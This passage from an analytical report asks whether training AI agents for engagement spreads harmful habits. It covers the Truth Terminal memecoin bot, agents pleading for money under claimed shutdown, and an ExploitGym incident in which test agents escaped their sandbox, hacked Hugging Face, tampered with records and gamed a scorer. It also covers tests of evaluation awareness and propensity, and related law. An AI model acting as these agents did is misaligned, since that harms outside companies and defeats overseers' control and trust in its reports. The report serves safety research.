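There is no good evidence that engagement was ever a training signal. CoinDesk says the bot's training data came to include posts that tagged it, but a model can respond to posts it has just read without being retrained on them. The other accounts of its training describe chat logs rather than likes or replies. The audience could still have influenced the bot indirectly, because posts that tagged it gave it subjects to write about. Ayrey may also have selected for engagement without meaning to, since a novel post is more likely to spread.

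### What the tokens were worth

News reports called Truth Terminal a millionaire, or nearly one, because of the tokens in its wallet. A token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence, which can be far more than anyone could get by selling them.

Suppose someone issues 10 million QUIP tokens, named after the imaginary joke bot, and the only place to sell them is an automated exchange holding 100,000 tokens and $100,000. Many such exchanges set prices by a simple rule, which is that the number of tokens they hold multiplied by the number of dollars they hold must stay the same after every trade:

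$$100{,}000 \times 100{,}000 = 10 \text{ billion}.$$

The price is $1, so QUIP has a market value of $10 million. A holder sells a million tokens, worth $1 million on paper. The exchange now has 1.1 million tokens, so its rule leaves it with 10 billion ÷ 1.1 million, or about $9,100, and the seller receives about $90,900. The price falls to less than a cent, and the market value of all the tokens falls to about $83,000. Sellers can never take out more than the $100,000 the exchange held at the start, however many tokens they sell.

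GOAT had many more buyers than this, so its holders could have sold more before the price collapsed. But the bot itself had far less money than GOAT's market value suggests. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* reports that the bot's public wallet held just over $500,000 in cryptocurrency when GOAT was worth almost $300 million. CoinDesk adds that other groups had sent the bot hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of their own tokens, hoping it would promote them too. Selling those tokens would have pushed their prices down as well.

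### Manipulation or crypto culture

In some accounts of how AI systems could take control, they get humans to act for them and give them resources. People who found the case alarming saw a goal-driven language model doing this through humour. Ayrey gave this reading some support when he told CIP that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness".

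Sceptics answered that the episode was much stronger evidence about crypto culture than about AI. A stranger made the token, Ayrey prompted the endorsement, and traders sent money because they enjoyed the joke or hoped to profit. A cartoon mascot with a large following might have attracted the same gifts, even though it can't plan anything.

Christiano's test is whether learning what a system chose makes an outcome seem more likely, and the bot's result is mixed. Someone who learned that the bot had answered Andreessen with an itemised list rather than another joke would think it more likely to get the money. The reply therefore counts to some extent as optimised for money, though almost any chatbot would produce a list if asked what it would do with a grant. Goal pursuit also requires adapting to obstacles. In MDZ's account, the bot responded to the missing Bitcoin address with an answer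 that would have destroyed the grant, and a human solved the problem.

The philosopher Seth Lazar took a position between these two in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again)* (2024), describing the bot as something between performance art, unorthodox alignment research and a pump-and-dump, a scheme in which people talk up an asset's price so they can sell it. He also thought the bot was an early sign of an economy in which AI agents take part. His reading fits the facts better than the alarmed one because it doesn't assume the bot planned anything.

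The case is very weak evidence of capability transfer. Nobody compared the bot's persuasiveness with that of the original Llama model or of Ayrey writing the jokes himself. The trials in which people signed petitions or gave away part of a bonus are much better evidence of what language models can get people to do. The case also shows no sign of disposition transfer from engagement. The bot sought attention because of the chat logs in its training data, so the case is closer to the experiments in which narrow training brought out a particular character.

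The bot's audience did bring in money that could pay for things other than jokes, although Ayrey probably controlled the spending. The audience also meant that by October the account was no longer low-stakes in Christiano's sense, because deleting an endorsement would not return the money traders had already spent on GOAT.

### Later agents that ask for money

On 21 October 2024, Ayrey disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT tokens. IQ.wiki, an online encyclopedia about cryptocurrency, reports that he said they were gifts he had not traded, and that he planned to move the bot's wallets to legal entities such as trusts. MDZ later put the bot's earnings at $66 million and reported that the bot could not spend them because the law does not provide for AIs owning money. Like GOAT's market value, that figure should not be read as cash. The same article says the bot first used Andreessen's grant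 to pay Ayrey $1,000 for access to an image generator, so somebody was evidently able to spend that earlier money.

By 2026, AI agents were asking for money often enough to annoy people. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes many agents that beg for $20, claim they will be shut down without it, and sometimes pretend to be children. These messages are evidence that agents ask for money, but not that people give it to them.

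Such pleas are also poor evidence that an agent is trying to survive. An operator may have told it to raise money, or may really intend to switch it off if it can't cover its costs, in which case its claim that it faces being switched off is true. Ayrey told CIP that when he first switched Truth Terminal on, before it had an audience that could reward such pleas, it said it did not want to be deleted. A model can produce these pleas because its training text contains similar ones.

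The kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues studied could still make the pleas more effective. If pretending to be a child raised more money, and an operator kept replacing the agents that raised the least with copies of those that raised the most, most agents would soon be pretending to be children.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of hidden text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

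Many of them found ways round both restrictions. At OpenAI's invitation, three outside researchers later spent six days on its premises studying the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

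According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's working servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

The trouble had begun in May, during training, with more routine tasks, two of which OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. One agent could not finish a spreadsheet because it had no access to the linked files, and it tried to get onto the internet to fetch them. Another needed a missing protein file and left a note asking whether other agents had it. More agents found such notes and left their own, and these became the first version of the message board.

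Impossible or very hard tasks also led to the attack in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### What the agents were after

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks, and could have submitted them. But a public description of the test had led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they found each flag, so they spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues judge that the attack grew out of this work, and that its main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. In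 both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test.

OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents had found the flags. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags at the start, so attacking another company gained them nothing. An agent that pursues a score acts on its beliefs about how people will measure it, and those beliefs can be wrong.

Some agents read the message board, decided that the attack was unethical and left. One recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised and paused, then carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which seems odd for a model that pursues only its own score. But some of these agents thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, so they may have judged that they had little to lose.

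Training may have contributed to the attack. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its systems for hidden files or scoring code became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, and that the training reinforced them. If this did help cause the attack, it is an example of disposition transfer from reward hacking on training tasks to harmful action in real systems. Jose and Stastny found the same kind of transfer in simulated situations.

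None of these cases involved engagement training, and it's unclear how well the comparison holds. A joke that nobody likes doesn't make the task impossible, because the next one may do better. But an agent rewarded for gaining followers could get similarly stuck if a platform stopped recommending its posts, which would give it a reason to find out how the platform ranks them. On X it could read the published code. An agent with the skills to break into computers might try to hack a platform that keeps its ranking secret, or might take over other people's accounts and use them to follow its own.

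Training on engagement might make agents more likely to deceive people. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents tampered with some of the records of their work, but that this only rarely seemed intended to deceive humans. They were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. A system trained on engagement is scored by people's reactions, so learning to fool its scorer would mean learning to fool people.

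The setting was also meant to be low-stakes, because agents confined to a test environment can't harm anyone outside it. Once they got out, preventing harm depended on people noticing in time. An internal team had seen unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym run, noticed the message board, and advised that the run could continue. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, a week after the main break-in had ended.

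### What one case can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. The Hugging Face attack shows that agents working for a test score can attack a real company, and Truth Terminal shows that a posting bot can attract large sums of money.

Cases like these do not show how often such things happen, because people hear about the exceptions. If $n$ joke bots are running and each has a probability $p$ of a windfall, the chance that at least one gets lucky is

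$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If 10,000 bots each have a one in 5,000 chance of getting lucky, the probability that at least one does is about 86%. Journalists would then write about the lucky bot, and almost nobody would hear about the thousands that earned nothing.

The rate is hard to state even for the Hugging Face attack, where investigators counted the agents. About 58% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% joined. The lower figure is better for estimating how common the behaviour was across the whole test, while the higher one is more useful for understanding what agents did once they had found the others. The 700 attackers are not 700 independent pieces of evidence, because they encouraged and instructed one another and nearly all probably ran on the same model. Greenblatt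 estimates that GPT‑5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

The rate also depends on the setup. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during ExploitGym. The tendency could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and surrounding software it has in ChatGPT. This is OpenAI's own measurement, but it is a reason not to assume that agents in ordinary use would behave like those in the incident.

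Causes are even harder to establish. A researcher would want to repeat the test with a copy of the model that had not been rewarded for probing OpenAI's systems, or with tasks that all had solutions. Wijk and colleagues could not question the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They studied only the week from 7 to 13 July, and relied on AI models to analyse most of the text because there was so much of it. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that OpenAI had limited the investigators to seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They also noted that one of the models used for the analysis, GPT‑5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack.

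The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and examine how training and deployment produced the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. A log could also show how often incidents happen, but only if companies recorded how many agents faced similar tasks without misbehaving.

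## Tests and rules that could detect transfer

A controlled experiment could separate the effect of engagement training from everything else that shaped a system, which case reports can't do. The methods already exist, and a small research group could run the experiment on an open-weight model.

### The missing experiment

The researchers would train two copies of the same language model to write posts for simulated users. Both copies would write on the same subjects for the same number of training steps. The engagement copy would earn reward for likes and replies, while the control copy's reward would not depend on whether anyone liked its posts. The researchers would then give both copies high-stakes tasks unrelated to posting, such as managing a company's backups or approving its payments, with simulated tools so that mistakes hurt nobody.

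The simplest way to give the control a neutral reward is to shuffle the likes, so that each post receives another post's likes. The control then gets the same rewards overall but has nothing to learn from them. It may therefore barely change, which would make the comparison unfair. A second control could be rewarded for something harmless that requires learning, such as fitting posts to a rhyme scheme, and trained until it differs from the starting model about as much as the engagement-trained model does.

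Suppose the engagement copy falsifies a record in 5% of runs and the control in 1%, a difference of 4 percentage points. The number of runs needed for each copy is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 5% and 1%, the formula gives about 280 runs per copy. With 2% and 1%, it gives about 2,300.

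The formula treats the runs as independent, but if one copy's training went wrong by chance, all of its runs would be affected. The researchers should therefore train several engagement copies and several controls, each with a different random order of examples. Five copies with 56 runs each would provide the 280 runs. But if results from the same copy had a correlation of only 0.02, the researchers would need 11 copies of each kind.

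Finding no violations would not show that the true rate is negligible. If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing none in 300 runs is $(1-r)^{300}$, which is still about 5% when $r$ is 1%. So 300 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of almost 1%, or nearly 10,000 violations in a million uses. Much lower rates can still matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, in which Astra, its flagship model, received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour such as disabling a monitoring system. At that rate, a random sample of 300 tasks would have an 83% chance of containing no flags.

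The tasks also have to allow a difference between the two copies to show. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which it could attack targets outside the exercise. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. If the missing experiment used only the more explicit instructions, both copies might score close to zero even if engagement training had changed one of them. The experiment should also include tasks in which the official route is blocked, since *Instrumental Choices* found that agents took forbidden shortcuts much more often in that situation.

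Each task needs a low-stakes and a high-stakes version. If the copy trained for engagement lied more than the control about losing a draft, but no more than the control about losing the only backup, its habit would have transferred to new tasks only when the stakes were low. Researchers could also vary the value of finishing the task, as *Alignment by Socialization* proposes.

### Measuring what a model would do

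The second half of the experiment is a propensity evaluation. In *PropensityBench* (2025), Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues separated what models would do from what they can do by giving them simulated dangerous tools. A model that can't carry out a cyberattack by itself can still choose a tool described as able to do it.

Each scenario gives an agent a safe tool and a harmful one. The instructions say that both achieve the objective, but warn against the harmful one and describe its consequences. Every valid call to the safe tool then returns an error, while messages increase the pressure on the agent, for example with a deadline or a shortage of money. There are 979 scenarios, each with six kinds of pressure, making 5,874 tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and *self-proliferation*, which includes an AI copying or deploying itself without permission.

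Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% under pressure, where a higher score means choosing the harmful tool more often. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tools had alarming names and 59.3% when they had innocent ones, although the descriptions and warnings were the same, so part of its apparent caution was a reaction to the names. An engagement-trained model could pass a test by reacting to names in the same way, so the missing experiment on transfer should describe the harm but give the harmful tools neutral names.

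These scores are weak evidence of how often a model would do harm in ordinary tasks, where the safe tool usually works. They are more useful for comparing models under identical conditions, which is all the missing experiment requires.

The theory of measuring propensities is still at an early stage. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that researchers mostly report propensities as simple averages, whereas capability tests can use *item response theory*, a method from exam scoring that estimates a person's ability and a question's difficulty together. The paper extends this method to propensities and tries it on four, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions outside one's knowledge. An average depends on which tasks the researchers chose. A score that accounted for how strongly each task elicits the behaviour would make it easier to compare results from low-stakes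 and high-stakes tasks.

It also helps to write the test after the model has finished training, so that the training can't have covered it. OpenAI did this for two of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions. In one, a second model had just refused the tested model permission for an action. The older GPT‑5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the tested model met a warning such as "access denied". Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This is some evidence that good habits can carry over to unfamiliar situations, though OpenAI notes that the test with warnings mostly covers low-stakes situations. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests of everyday use. The objection seems right for high-stakes goal pursuit,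 because a model that respects a locked folder might still behave differently when managing a company's savings.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make a model behave better, but it can also make it behave worse, for example if the model believes nothing in the simulation is real. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether its purpose was to get a useful answer or to assess the model.

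Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, with ties counted as half. Guessing would score 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model in each commercial family did better than the older ones. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen in a few months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models.

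A model that recognises a test when asked about it may not have noticed during the task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes this point about tests that question a model afterwards. Researchers can instead search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this gives only a lower bound, because models can notice a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reports such unspoken awareness in its Mythos 5 model. The company looked for it in the later Mythos 5.2 by examining the model's internal activity during simulated audits. The LessWrong user cheema discusses the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The table shows how much the rates vary with the model, setting and method.

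| Setting | How researchers detected awareness | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of deception and sabotage by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator | Written reasoning, very high effort | GPT‑5.5 | 27.7% |
| | | GPT‑6 Astra | 41.1% |
| | Written reasoning, maximum effort | GPT‑6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Simulated coding work at OpenAI | Written reasoning | GPT‑5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| | | GPT‑6 Astra | 9.6% |
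| Anthropic's simulated audits | Internal activity linked to a choice | Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| | | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction, because awareness was so common and testing lasted only three days. Anthropic's figures are more worrying in one respect, because they count only cases in which awareness seemed to influence the model's behaviour. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how large that influence was, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

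In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), LessWrong user peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task in which it could cheat. Adding a sentence that said the environment was part of a benchmark reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same change reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

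OpenAI's researchers found the reverse. All six models they compared did worse in the test with warnings than in similar situations from real coding work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. How they interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. Models that correctly inferred that they should respect the warning did so 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that took it for a malicious instruction they should resist. The real situations matched the test only roughly, so some of the gap between test and real runs may have other causes.

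A researcher therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that it always makes a model look safer. Awareness could also hide an effect of engagement training if that training makes a model quicker to spot tests, as Baek and colleagues found with sycophancy training. Suppose neither the engagement copy nor the control ever misbehaves when it notices the test. If the engagement copy notices 60% of the time and misbehaves in 5% of the remaining runs, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 2%. If the control notices 20% of the time and misbehaves in 2.5% of the remaining runs, its measured rate is also 2%. The experiment would find no difference, although the engagement copy is twice as likely to misbehave when it thinks the situation is real.

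One check is to tell both copies in some runs that they are in a test, as peralice did, and compare how much each copy's behaviour changes. Another is to make the test more realistic. OpenAI built its simulation from past coding tasks, then showed a model pairs of real and simulated records and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. Excluding runs in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That comparison could still be affected if a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

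### Forecasting the side effects of training

Running the full experiment for every new reward would be slow, so it would help to predict side effects from the model and the planned training. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues studied how training a model to follow one value changes how well it follows others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, trained separate copies of four open-weight models on one value each, and tested how each copy behaved when other values conflicted.

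Suppose a model follows a value in a share $a$ of the conflicts before training and $a'$ afterwards. They measured the side effect as

$$G = \frac{a' - a}{1 - a} \ \text{ if } a' \ge a, \qquad G = \frac{a' - a}{a} \ \text{ otherwise}.$$

If training on politeness raised a model's honesty from 60% to 70% of conflicts, it would have closed a quarter of the remaining gap, so $G$ would be 0.25. If honesty fell to 45%, $G$ would be −0.25. (Politeness and the percentages are invented.)

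They then tried to predict these effects before training. One method measures the average difference in the model's internal activity when it processes answers that follow a value and answers that oppose it. This gives each value a direction, and values with similar directions should move together in training. The best methods based on internal activity reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, while comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05. If the effects follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.45 means the forecast would correctly identify the larger of two possible side effects about 65% of the time, compared with about 52% for the written descriptions.

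Judging a reward by its description is therefore risky. A model could represent "write posts that people enjoy" and falsifying a backup log in similar ways, even though the two may sound unrelated. In Blank and colleagues' work on sycophancy, a habit spread through examples that did not show it, which gives a similar reason for looking inside the model.

To apply the method to Quip, a researcher could collect pairs of posts that won and lost an audience, find the direction that separates them inside the model, and compare it with the directions for honest reporting and for obeying restrictions. A strong overlap with dishonesty would be a reason to run the missing experiment before anything else, but the forecasts are wrong too often for a weak overlap to justify skipping it. Liu and colleagues trained models on stated values rather than audience reactions, and predicted which side effects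 would be larger, not the rate of a rare and disastrous act.

The earlier research they cite suggests where to look first. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and raised their error rates. Carson Denison and colleagues studied whether models that learn sycophancy and other easy ways of gaming a reward go on to tamper with the reward itself. That is close to the disposition transfer at issue here, although the sycophancy was rewarded in an artificial task rather than for winning an audience.

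### What the laws require

Laws relevant to this question address either engagement and manipulation, mostly in consumer products, or severe risk from the most capable models. Every law in the table except New York's is scheduled to apply by December 2026.

| Rule | Takes effect | Relevant duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | Do not use AI to manipulate people in ways likely to cause significant harm |
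| EU Digital Services Act | Fully from February 2024 | The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks of their services, including their feeds |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI, have a procedure for suicidal users and add protections for minors |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | July 2026 | Protect users from harms such as emotional dependence |
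| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models must test them and reduce severe risks |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Duties similar to those in SB 53 |

None of these laws would require a developer to compare an engagement-trained model with a control, though some come closer than others.

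Article 5 applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a system may be banned for using manipulative techniques it learned from human feedback, even if nobody intended it to learn them. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to encourage drug use might fall under the ban if a company released it. But the article doesn't prescribe a test for manipulation, and a company that doesn't check for it is unlikely to notice manipulation that targets only 2% of its users.

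The Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring experiments. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks to elections, minors and mental health every year, consider how their recommender systems contribute, and pay for an independent audit. A regulator could reasonably expect such a platform to test whether a ranker optimised for clicks over several months changes users' opinions. The regulator would have less reason to ask whether the same reward would make an agent falsify records, because the Act covers risks from the platform's own service. Quip's operator would have no such duty because he runs an account, not a platform.

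SB 243 regulates what companion chatbots do in conversation. For example, every three hours an operator must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted the use of unpredictable rewards to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision. The law therefore leaves companies free to train chatbots on time spent or ratings.

China's rules come closest to addressing the training objective. A draft published by the country's internet regulator in December 2025 prohibited providers from adopting replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction as design goals. It also required a security assessment once a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Banning these design goals could remove some engagement rewards without anyone testing what they teach a model. The ban would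 not cover a company that set out to maximise customer satisfaction and produced dependence by accident, unless the regulator inferred the goal from the result.

### Rules on severe risk

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring the missing experiment. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Signatories must examine four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must consider what a model can do and what it tends to do, including whether it tends to deceive people or seek power.

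A signatory could satisfy these duties by testing the finished model. Those tests might show that the model deceives people, which is what a regulator most needs to know, but they would not show whether engagement training caused the deception. The cause matters when a company decides what to change. If user ratings were responsible, more safety training might teach the model to pass the tests while the ratings kept rewarding deception, as happened in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

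The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to document what each model is designed to optimise for and to give that documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The AI Office could learn that a developer had used engagement as a reward and ask how the model behaved before and after that training. This would be an easy step towards the experiment, because the developer may already have saved both versions.

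Most of this would not apply to a small operator. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original. A year of fine-tuning on jokes would use far less. The original developer would have tested the model before Quip's operator changed it, but nobody would have to test it afterwards.

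SB 53 and the RAISE Act concern catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with mass-casualty weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks, but they choose the methods. SB 53 could cover an engagement-trained agent that took over a platform's servers, but probably not a chatbot that gradually persuaded millions of people of something false, however great the total harm.

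Companies' own frameworks have the same gap. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and note that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary. The frameworks typically require a company to add safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an additional check, an alignment evaluation that can block a model's use inside the company. This evaluation could detect a disposition produced by engagement training, but only if it included tests for that disposition.

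Harmful manipulation falls under both groups of rules. Article 5 prohibits it as a harm to the people a system manipulates, and the code requires developers of the largest models to assess it as a danger to society. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025 and left it to its other policies, whereas Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. The overlap between the two groups of rules is probably the best legal route to tests of capability transfer, since a developer that must measure persuasion could do so before and after training on engagement. This route is less suited to disposition transfer, because the habit might begin as mild flattery that no rule forbids and reappear in a backup log that nobody would examine for manipulation.

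### Evaluators inside companies

One proposal would place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with continuing access to models, staff and training records. Outside testers usually see a model late and briefly. Apollo had access to Astra for three days and could read its written reasoning on two of them. It could not read GPT‑5.6 Sol's reasoning. An embedded evaluator could test versions saved during training, find out which rewards the company used, and ask for a control copy trained without user ratings.

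Inside access can produce evidence that is awkward for the company. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi reports METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. He argues that this conflicts with Anthropic's decision that its latest model had not crossed a threshold for autonomous research. Anthropic still made that decision itself, even though METR could provide the estimate.

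Evaluators who depend on a company for access may also hesitate to publish criticism, and the company may not want outsiders to see commercially valuable training methods. A regulator could reduce both problems by guaranteeing access and setting confidentiality rules. There would still be too few qualified evaluators to test every company that fine-tunes a chatbot.

The missing experiment need not be expensive. It needs at most a few thousand test runs, unless the expected difference is very small, and the main expense is fine-tuning the copies. That could cost a lot for a frontier model, so evaluators could start with a smaller model and repeat only the most worrying results on the large one. A null result from the smaller model would be weak evidence against transfer in the large one, since smaller models may lack the skills to plan or recognise an opportunity.

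### Safety cases before training

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some proposals would require one before a developer starts training. For engagement training, the developer might have to show that the reward doesn't favour deception, that any deception learned wouldn't spread to other tasks, or that the system couldn't do serious harm even if the deception spread.

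Before training, there is no finished model to test, so a developer would have to rely on forecasts such as those of Liu and colleagues and on experiments with smaller models. A correlation of 0.45 is useful for deciding what to test, but it is too weak to support a claim that nothing dangerous will happen. Tests of the finished model can't be fully relied on either while models can recognise them. A polished safety case built on this evidence could give regulators more confidence than it deserves. Li and colleagues suggest reporting measurements of evaluation awareness alongside test results, which would at least show how much a safety case depends on tests the model can recognise.

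Testing could also burden harmless products. Suppose 10 of 1,000 engagement-trained products would behave dangerously if they had the means, and a test catches 80% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 8 dangerous products and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 14% of the flagged products would be dangerous. Each false alarm could delay a small company by months.

This is a good reason not to demand a full safety case for every recommender or joke bot. The requirement could instead depend on what the system can do. For a feed ranker that can only order posts, a short statement of its available actions could be enough to address high-stakes goal pursuit, though the platform would still have to deal with the gradual effects of its feeds. An agent that can spend money, run code or reach millions of people without approval would also need evidence about its disposition.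 Quip's operator would need only the short statement while he approved every post and kept the bot away from the wallet. He would need much stronger evidence once he let it post and spend by itself.
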